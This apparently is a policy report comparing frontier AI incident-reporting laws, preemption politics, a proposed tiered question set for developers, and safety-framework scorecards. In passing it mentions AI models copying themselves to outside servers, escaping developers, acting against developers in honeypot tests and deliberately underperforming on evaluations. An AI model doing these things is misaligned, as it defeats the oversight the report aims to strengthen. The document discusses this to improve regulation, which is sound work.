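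California could still hear about the theft from an employee, even though the company had no duty to tell anyone in the state. The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include theft of model weights that causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees have special protection, but it doesn't change what the company must report. A protected employee could tell the attorney general if they reasonably believed that the developer's activities created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

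In Europe, the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which METR confirms includes the theft of model weights. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists the required contents, including a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and the root cause. The three states' forms require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

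A developer that had not signed the Code could more easily argue that it need not report stolen weights, because the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention them. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's draft guidance on incident reports doesn't settle whether the theft must be reported, because it deals with high-risk AI systems and leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

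Now suppose that on Monday 3 May the developer learns that somebody used the stolen model in an attack that injured a hospital patient. The theft is now a critical safety incident, so the developer must report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday 6 May, 72 hours after it had enough facts for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and to California by 18 May. If other patients are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. But the thief is running the model on different computers, so the developer may never learn of the injury. Under the states' definition, whether they are warned depends on facts that the developer is badly placed to discover.

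The three state laws would all fail here because they share one sentence. Copying it made compliance easier for developers, but it also means that the New York and Illinois laws repeat California's mistake. The European Code, which was drafted separately, covers the theft. Regulators that rely on a single list run the same risk as the states, because they would all share any error in it.

### Duties to investors and government customers

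The state laws preserve a developer's duties under other laws, including the SEC's disclosure rule. If the company decides on the day of the theft that it is material, it must tell investors by Friday 5 March, one day before the European deadline. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, as it plausibly could here.

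Investors might therefore learn of the theft before any state safety agency does. They would want to know whether a competitor could now copy the product, and they would focus on the fall in share value, which the state laws do not cover. A privately held developer has no equivalent duty to disclose the theft to the public.

Defense Department contractors must report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery. The duty applies if an incident affects protected defence information, a system that holds it, or the contractor's ability to provide operationally critical support. Theft of model weights from an ordinary research server might not trigger the duty. If the same server also held a version of the model trained on protected defence data, the developer would have to report the theft. Contracts with other departments can add their own deadlines, and SB 53 does not apply where it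 strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

CIRCIA may eventually require a report to CISA as well, if its final rule covers the developer. If the thief also took customers' conversations, privacy laws such as the GDPR could require further notices. None of these duties reliably fills the gap in the state laws, because each depends on the theft's effect on investors, the type of server, the developer's sector or the presence of personal data, rather than on how dangerous the stolen model is.

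### When one law accepts compliance with another

All three states allow limited reciprocity with the federal government. In California, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on incident reports. The federal rules must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but they need not require a report to California.

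To use this option, a developer declares its intention to Cal OES. California then treats it as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it follows the federal ones. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates California law, so the state's attorney general could seek a penalty for a missed federal report. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer qualify.

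| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Federal rules must include audits | No | No | Yes |
| Duties the developer can satisfy this way | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| State gets a copy of each incident report | Not required | At the same time as the federal agency | Not required |

New York's version is the most practical for regulators, because the developer writes one report and the state still receives a copy. Illinois offers the largest benefit but sets the hardest conditions, since the federal rules must also require independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those Illinois requires. The Illinois agency has to designate one or more federal rules that meet these conditions, which will be a problem if none exists.

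There is no obvious federal candidate yet. CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline would be fast enough for New York, but its rule will be about cyber incidents in general and would not cover cases where a model injured people without a cyber incident. In June 2026 the White House created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. The states' clauses allow them to accept guidance documents as well as binding rules, but access before release does not replace an incident report afterwards.

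None of these clauses lets a developer satisfy one state's law by reporting to another state or by following the European Code. After an injury, a developer that told New York within 72 hours would still have to tell California, even though California requires the same facts and allows 15 days. The simplest remedy would be for each state to accept a copy of the others' form. Three legislatures would have to pass small amendments, but they would not have to agree on new definitions.

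### The federal government's position

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge such laws. According to CSIS, the order also created a task force to litigate these challenges and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws.

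An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration can ask a court to strike one down, or Congress can preempt it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

The administration became more interested in safety the following month, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Officials considered requiring a government review before release, but the June order made it voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, now has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS concludes that the deregulatory approach is still firm but has limits.

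### The cases for and against preemption

The administration argues that the country needs a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones". An AI model can be used across state borders as soon as it goes online, so a developer in California might have to follow the strictest rule of any state where it has customers. Supporters of preemption also think the time and money spent dealing with different state rules are a disadvantage in the competition with China.

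Supporters of state laws reply that there is no national standard to disrupt. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Illinois governor JB Pritzker said when he signed SB 315, according to Capitol News Illinois. He argued that they had not done so because many of them were captive to special interests that profit from an unregulated industry, and that the states could build a common approach themselves. CSIS makes a less political case, that the states are useful test beds whose experience should inform a federal law.

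State frontier AI laws are a weak example of conflicting rules. Only three states have them, and a developer can meet all three incident deadlines by sending the same short report within 72 hours. The main extra work comes from registration statements and fees in New York and Illinois, and from the Illinois audit. The case for preemption is stronger where state AI laws conflict, and states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on other subjects. Michigan and Massachusetts are also considering frontier bills, so the frontier laws may not stay this similar.

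California and Illinois accept part of the argument for uniform rules, since both limit what their own cities can regulate. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Their approach differs from the White House's in that they replaced local rules with a statewide one. Much of the dispute is therefore about what Congress would enact in place of the state laws it preempts.

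The draft Great American AI Act would preempt state rules for three years and, in exchange, have licensed verifiers audit developers every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. If it passed in mid-2027 and displaced Illinois's SB 315, the first Illinois audits would never take place, but federal ones could start instead. Without preemption, the same federal audits might help satisfy Illinois's test for accepting federal rules, if the federal incident reporting rules were also strict enough. A federal law could then remove much of the duplication without displacing the state laws.

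A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is before the House. Neither proposal is likely to become law in the few weeks left of this Congress unless its supporters can attach it to a must-pass bill. If neither passes, the members elected in November will have to start again. Preemption would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate, where almost no one supported the 2025 moratorium. A bill with real federal duties might attract senators who opposed a simple ban on state laws.

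Developers can't plan on either outcome yet. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect before the new Congress could realistically act. A three-year preemption passed in mid-2027 would expire in mid-2030, and the state laws could then apply again unless Congress renewed the preemption.

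## What would a shared, tiered question set for frontier AI developers contain?

Parts of a shared question set for frontier AI developers exist, but nobody appears to have published a complete one that merges several regulators' provisions and has tiers based on impact.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposed three ways to find gaps in a developer's defences: listing the jobs an organisation has to do, such as governance and insider security; going through the stages of developing a model; and cataloguing attackers' methods. It recommended starting with the list of jobs, because NIST had already done much of that work.

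They also asked NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to write a detailed catalogue of controls. AI had no equivalent of NIST's general security catalogue, which had about 1,000 controls. When they compared their lists with the voluntary promises that leading developers made in July 2023, they found gaps in pre-release reviews, monitoring after release and incident response.

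### What exists now

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for an imaginary developer. Its November 2025 version marks which passages come from the EU AI Act or its Code of Practice, which come from California's SB 53, and which come from neither, giving drafters a partial crosswalk between the two regimes. METR has put the text in the public domain, so anyone may alter it, which the CRI Profile's licence does not allow. However, the template shows what a developer might promise rather than what an assessor should ask, and METR does not believe that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

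NIST has concentrated on cybersecurity. In December 2025 it published a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI considerations to the outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework, according to Inside Privacy. The law firm Goodwin (2026) presents the profile as an additional tool for New York's financial firms, some of which may already use the CRI Profile. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of controls to AI. Crowell & Moring lists generative AI and AI agents among the uses covered, but not training a frontier model. In a discussion paper on revising the Cyber AI Profile, NIST (2026) favours separating developers, deployers and end users so that somebody is explicitly responsible for the risk from the model itself.

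The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, has a much longer list of questions. Its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) asks, for example, whether a firm reviews its audit policies annually, and leaves space for evidence. It has 320 questions based on 247 controls, 13 of which concern model security, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). Some frontier developers already answer questions like these for their customers. Anthropic and Microsoft have submitted to the alliance's AI assurance programme, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), and the alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* include answers to its general cloud questionnaire.

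The published mapping does not establish Security Boulevard's claim that the matrix gives companies "multi-jurisdictional compliance reach". Bregkou reports that 50 of the 247 controls have a full match in the EU AI Act, 112 a partial match and 85 none. These counts measure how much of the matrix is in the Act, but a developer that wants to comply needs to know how much of the Act the matrix covers. The counts could be the same even if the matrix left out half of the Act's duties.

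The Cloud Security Alliance has started to add the gravest risks, including loss of human oversight. Its *Catastrophic Risk Annex* project aims to write controls for these risks and test them in pilot audits during 2027, and is due to finish that December. The annex may become the nearest thing to a question set for frontier risks, but work on it only began in June 2026.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is a shorter questionnaire that already covers many of the right subjects, including how a company sets thresholds for severe risks, who decides on a release and whether the board oversees AI risk. More than 50 organisations have pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral (OECD, 2026). It assigns questions by a company's role, so a model developer gets some that a company using the model does not. Because it does not also sort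 companies by the harm they could cause, OpenAI and a start-up with a small language model would both count simply as model developers.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the Profile's method. It sets out one reporting standard for California, New York and the European Code, with references to individual provisions, examples of evidence and more detail when risk has risen sharply. It covers only a developer's own use of its models and came out before Illinois passed its law. Delaney and colleagues encourage the Frontier Model Forum or regulators to turn such reports into standard templates.

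### Seven example statements

The statements below are this reference's own example of a core set, and no regulator or developer has tested them. State provisions are from section 22757.12 of California's SB 53 unless the table gives another section. New York and Illinois have similar lists of topics.

| Statement | Type | California | EU Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access:** We know which people, programs and AI agents can copy each model's weights, and we review the list every quarter. | Carries over | (a)(7) | Commitment 6 | Access list, log extracts, latest reviews |
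| **Board:** Our board has made a named executive responsible for severe model risks and reviews that person's work at least twice a year. | Carries over | (a)(9) | Measures 8.1, 8.2 | Minutes, reporting lines, budget |
| **Incidents:** In the past year we have rehearsed our response to stolen weights, loss of control and serious misuse. | Needs adapting | (a)(8); § 22757.13 | Measure 9.3 | Plan, exercise record, list of authorities and deadlines |
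| **Attackers:** We have named the strongest attackers our weight security can stop, and outsiders have tested this. | Needs adapting | (a)(7) | Commitment 6, Appendix 4 | Threat model, test report, unfixed flaws |
| **Thresholds:** Before testing a model, we write down which results would require more safeguards or stop its release. | New | (a)(2), (a)(3) | Measures 4.1, 5.1 | Dated thresholds, methods, full results |
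| **Internal use:** Before giving an unreleased model wide access to our systems, we record why the remaining risk is acceptable. | New | (a)(4), (a)(10), (d) | Measures 7.1, 7.3, Appendix 4.4 | Permissions, monitoring records, misbehaviour logs |
| **Release:** We release a model only after the responsible executive has judged its remaining risk acceptable under written criteria. | New | (a)(4) | Measures 4.2, 7.2 | Signed decision, main counterarguments, objections from staff |

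The access statement would be familiar to a bank's security team, except that its list must include AI agents, which may have more access than most employees. Drafters could reuse much of the wording in the OECD's form, which already has tick boxes for multi-factor authentication and access logs.

Even this statement omits differences in which models are covered. SB 53 specifically covers unreleased weights, while the Code covers a model throughout its life but exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A regulator would therefore need a separate answer for each model, because a single "yes" might be true of the company's flagship but false of an experimental version on a researcher's server.

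The board statement also closely resembles statements used in banking. However, the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility at every level, including oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). A developer with a diligent board and an executive could confirm the merged statement even if the executive has nobody to check the safety team's work. An assessor who reads the reporting lines should be able to see this gap.

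Firms can keep their usual incident response plans and rehearsals but need new scenarios, because resetting passwords does little against a model that has copied itself to an outside server. The merged statement also omits reporting triggers and deadlines, since these can differ between jurisdictions. For example, a theft of model weights that is reportable in Europe may not be reportable in California. Each authority would need a supplement covering its own triggers and deadlines.

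### RAND's five security levels

The statement about attackers needs a scale, because every developer can stop some attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, provides one. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It also defines five security levels and suggests measures for reaching each one.

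| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. SL5 is still largely a plan. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

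A developer's answer to the merged statement has to include its security level. The state laws set no minimum, so a developer that could stop only amateurs might confirm the statement and comply with those laws, but the Code's minimum is closer to SL3.

*Algorithmic insights*, the knowledge of how to train a better model, are also worth stealing, and RAND has extended the levels to cover them. A developer can keep weights on a few secure servers, but insights are also in documents and employees' heads, and an employee can leak one in a conversation. A question set limited to weights would miss the risk that a thief learns enough to train a similar model.

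### What is new, and what merging hides

Capability thresholds have no equivalent in ordinary cybersecurity, because a bank's login system does not become more dangerous as it improves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds the Forum's members use for cyberattacks. Most members have some version of two thresholds, one for a model that greatly helps people with little expertise and one for a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself.

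Their wording differs much more than this agreement suggests. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. One of Meta's is the automated compromise of a well-protected company network. All three companies could confirm the merged statement on thresholds, and a regulator would learn that each has a threshold but not that the thresholds differ. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must still judge for themselves what "significant" means.

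The statement should therefore come with the threshold and the test results. Regulators could also choose one common test and ask every developer for results on it, in addition to results from the developer's own tests. This would let regulators compare the models, though it would not settle what level of capability is acceptable.

For internal use, Delaney and colleagues organise the evidence around whether a model or a malicious employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. For the model's motive, a developer might report *honeypot* tests, in which the model seems to have an unmonitored chance to act against the developer. For opportunity, it might report what the model can change and who monitors it. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting details of defences against employees in a confidential annex, because publishing them would help malicious employees get around those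 defences.

Their standard goes beyond the legal minimum, and they accept that the European rules are less clear than the American ones about internal use. Merging these rules erases that difference in legal force. It also drops California's regular summaries, because the example statement only requires a record before wide use begins, so a model whose permissions grow a little each week might never need a new record.

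Merging the states' requirements with the Code's makes the release statement stricter for some developers. The states want a developer to review its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The Code goes further and bases the decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An American developer that has not signed the Code might have to answer "no" without breaking any law, so the question set should mark which developers each part of the statement binds.

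### Five ways to sort developers

Training compute is the easiest basis for tiers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a regime with a high-risk tier above 10²⁶ operations and a medium-risk tier from 10²³ to 10²⁶. A developer knows approximately how much compute it will use before training begins, so it can have security in place before there are any weights to steal. But a model trained with more compute isn't necessarily more dangerous.

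Revenue is a poor guide to harm, since a well-funded start-up may have a frontier model and hardly any customers.

Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about, but the results arrive late, depend on the quality of the tests and may understate a model's capability if it deliberately underperforms. A developer that wants to protect the weights from the start also has to forecast the results.

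A tier based on internal use would cover models that the public cannot access. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a tier based on public release would have applied at least six weeks late. But permissions for internal use change constantly, and outsiders can't see them.

The security level that a model's weights need depends on the model's capabilities and the attackers they would attract. For example, an earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* sets security level 3 (SL3) for models with dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities and at least SL4 for models that can automate much of AI research. The required level is a useful target, but it adds little for sorting developers because someone has to measure the capabilities first.

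### A possible rule

The following rule, also an illustration, uses compute to find developers and then sorts their models by capability and internal use. It builds on the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion to start with compute and then compare a model with a reference model. A developer enters the scheme if it has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or if inexpensive initial tests cannot rule out that one of its models, of any size, could seriously help someone with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack.

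| Tier | Capability | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Tests cannot rule out serious help with a catastrophe | The model can change important systems with little human review |
| Standard | Tests rule this out, but no downloadable model is more capable | Employees use the model widely and review its changes |
| Basic | A downloadable model is more capable, and tests rule out serious help | Testing and routine office work only |

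Each model goes into the higher of its two tiers. Revenue affects only how much time and help a developer gets. One of the questions is what security level is required.

Consider three imaginary developers:

| | Large closed developer | Open-weight developer | Biology developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $200 million | $5 million |
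| Above the states' compute threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Above the EU's compute threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability | Full | Full, once users remove the safeguards | Full, for biology |
| Internal use | Full | Standard | Basic |
| Weight security needed | SL4 or higher | SL3 until release | SL3 |
| Tier of its most dangerous model | Full | Full | Full, for biology |

The large closed developer is easy to place because every basis for tiering puts it in the full tier. Its unreleased model writes and runs experiments with little review, so it would belong there even if its test results were reassuring.

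The open-weight developer lets anyone download its model. The model might get a good result on a cyberattack test because it refuses to help, but users can train those refusals away, so the developer should test a version without them. In this example, testing that version moves the model from the standard tier to the full one.

Releasing a model's weights also makes the required security level misleading. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer needs to keep them secret, although the model could do just as much harm as before. A tier based on weight security would therefore fall just when the developer lost the ability to withdraw the model. For such models, the questions about thresholds and the release decision matter much more than the one about access, and the developer needs to answer them before release.

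An open release can also loosen the requirements on competitors. Under the Code's exemption, a closed model no longer needs the same weight security once somebody publishes a more capable one. That is reasonable if the public model is better at everything, but a closed model could be weaker overall and still better at biology. The illustrative rule applies its capability test to each danger separately, so it keeps such a model out of the basic tier.

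The biology developer has 20 employees and a model that designs proteins. It falls below both the compute and revenue thresholds, and the state laws cover only general-purpose models. The initial test would identify it if the developer knew it had to run one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* takes a similar approach, starting with low-cost evaluations and adding more demanding measures for models that turn out to need them.

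This developer shouldn't have to answer questions about AI agents or cyberattacks that have nothing to do with its product. It would still need strong security, which may be expensive for a company of 20 people. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms see security rules for defence contractors as a barrier to the defence market, and that the government has offered free counselling and training. Similar help would be better than a lower tier, because a model stolen from a small company is no less dangerous.

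### Tiers for companies and for models

A large developer might have eight models in use, including an old one that handles customer service emails. Requiring a full set of tests for weapons-related capabilities on that model every year would be wasteful. But the board, the incident plan and the login system are the same for all eight. A frontier developer therefore probably needs a tier for each model as well as one for the company.

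The company should answer the common questions at the level of its highest-rated model. Otherwise an attacker might reach the most dangerous model through a weakly protected server for the email model on the same network. For short-lived experimental versions, Delaney and colleagues also suggest that the company report on the riskiest of a group of similar models and explain why the argument covers the rest.

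Sorting the companies themselves would save very little. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Suppose that there are 12 developers, that the full set has 200 questions, and that a lower tier has 130, which is about the same proportion as in the current CRI Profile. If ten developers belong in the full tier:

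10 × 200 + 2 × 130 = 2,260 answers, instead of 2,400.

That is a saving of 6 percent. With 1,000 banks, 20 of them in the top tier, the same two question sets would save 34 percent. Tiering works well for banks because most of them are small.

Tiers for models save more. Suppose the large developer has 60 questions about the company and up to 140 about each model. If only two of its eight models need all 140 and the other six need 40 each:

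60 + 2 × 140 + 6 × 40 = 580 answers, instead of 1,180.

These numbers are invented, but the saving of about half depends mainly on how many of a developer's models are old or weak, which is easy to check. The developer could save more by citing recent tests that are still valid. Because there are so few frontier developers, regulators could also write some questions for each one, which would be impossible with thousands of banks.

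### Who would own the questions?

Mitch and colleagues studied seven security regimes in American industries and compared possible arrangements for AI. They expect a government regulator to achieve the strongest security and the widest compliance, but at the highest cost to industry. A regulator would also need new legislation. A certification scheme run by an industry consortium would be cheaper for developers and could draw on their expertise, but it might adopt weak standards to get companies to join.

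The CRI Profile is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for industry ownership. Banks wrote their own questions knowing that examiners with legal powers would still visit. Mitch and colleagues found that even industry-led schemes such as NERC, which sets standards for the North American power grid, rely on government-authorised powers, and frontier AI has no equivalent. The banks' drafting sessions also involved more than 150 institutions with different businesses, whereas five to fifteen developers are much more likely to share an interest in leaving something out.

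Even in good faith, a drafter from a developer would naturally prefer evidence that the company already collects, and words such as "significant" that every member can accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median. Questions based only on what developers already do would leave out much of the other 46 percent.

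Excluding developers would also be a mistake, because outsiders may not know what logs exist or which controls would halt research. The group behind the SL5 standard has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators and security researchers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. This mix is better than a group made up only of developers, though a list of participants does not show whose view prevails when they disagree.

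Standards bodies are more independent but have their own weaknesses. NIST can't make anyone answer, and American guidance would not bind the EU's AI Office. The OECD works across borders but can't punish false answers. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, funds the Cloud Security Alliance's annex, so developers aren't paying for the questions. But a grant for the first version doesn't guarantee funding for later updates, and the bank regulators' questionnaire became obsolete because nobody kept it current.

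It would probably be best for a standards body, with developers in the minority, to draft the questions and for each regulator to decide which of its provisions a question covers. Regulators could also add their own questions. The standards body should publish the questions it rejects, with reasons. If developers persuaded it to drop a question about AI agents' permissions, for instance, a regulator could see this and ask the question anyway.

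Annual revisions would keep answers comparable from year to year, but frontier AI can change a lot in a year. The Code's chairs wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. A question set needs one too. If a model escaped from one developer by a method the questions didn't cover, regulators would want answers about it from the other developers that week.

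## Could the answers show whether a developer manages its risks well?

A regulator reading a developer's answers wants to know whether the developer has a policy, whether its staff follow it, and whether following it makes anyone safer. In the example statement, a developer confirms that it reviews every quarter who can copy its model weights. The regulator can check that the policy exists by reading it, but needs the dated reviews, and probably some access logs, to find out whether staff follow it. Even reviews done on time may do little good if the reviewer approves every name or a thief is using an authorised person's account.

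Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes an example of practice falling short of policy. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, which affected its protection against chemical and biological misuse. If a regulator had asked during those months whether Anthropic screened for such misuse, the company could have said yes in good faith and attached the policy.

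### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring of developers' written policies is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and four colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI released in December 2025. They assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They read only the frameworks, because system cards and research papers may describe something a company did once without promising to repeat it.

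Their 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published earlier in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- *Identification* covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could cause harm.
- *Analysis* covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements trigger which safeguards.
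- *Treatment* covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring of them.
- *Governance* covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it.

Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A 25 means the framework partially addresses the criterion with limited information, and a 50 means it addresses the criterion moderately, with important gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". For example, one criterion is whether a company describes the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored 75 because it lists specific catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, while Google DeepMind scored 10 because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

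| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
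| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row describes a hypothetical company that copies its peers' best practice on every criterion. It would score 75 percent for governance, so a regulator could ask demanding questions about boards and auditors now and point to a developer that already has a good answer. It would score only 39 percent for analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is that developers haven't adopted existing practices, while the methods needed for analysis may not exist yet.

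None of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified before. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of bypass attempts that succeed. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Scores were much higher for how companies decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent.

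The criteria are deliberately aspirational and the weights reflect the researchers' judgement of what matters, so the low totals don't mean that developers do only a fifth of what they should.

### How far to trust the scores

One researcher drafted the scores for three of the dimensions, and another drafted those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. This process should catch careless errors, but it doesn't produce two independent sets of scores, so a rate of agreement can't be calculated. The team published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check the judgements.

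If the 65 criteria had equal weight, settling a disagreement by raising one score from 25 to 50 would add 25/65, or about 0.4 points, to the total. Three such increases would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but lifting Cohere to the top would take dozens. The broad groups are therefore more reliable than the exact ranking. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

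The choice of documents affects the scores even more than the choice of raters. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which also counted things outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. A regulator that published a single score for each developer would have to explain which of these comparisons it was making.

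SaferAI's previous round, in 2024, considered all public documents, so comparing its scores with the later study's cannot show whether the companies improved. Two companies revised their frameworks during the later study, and both frameworks became vaguer in places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as accelerating AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Its new version refers only to "historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Neither company explained these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' practices also became weaker.

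Anthropic's score applies to a policy it has since replaced. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on what every frontier developer does. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and external review. A new score would probably be lower on some criteria and higher on others.

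A more recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), uses different criteria and covers evidence up to 3 June. It found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". It also concluded that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to practice. The institute also surveys companies on matters such as whistleblowing policies, so some developers already receive a standard questionnaire about safety.

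Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. A company may have better safeguards than it publishes, or may not follow what it has published. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. A framework can also score well with danger thresholds that are much too high to be useful, because the criteria assess whether a process exists, not how good it is.

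### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders can learn more if a developer gives them access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow the improvement. This matters for risk management because safeguards that take a year to build may be ready too late if the models improve twice as fast.

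METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describe the assessment's sources, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, spending on AI agents, internal documents and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

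METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, but it considered that number very uncertain.

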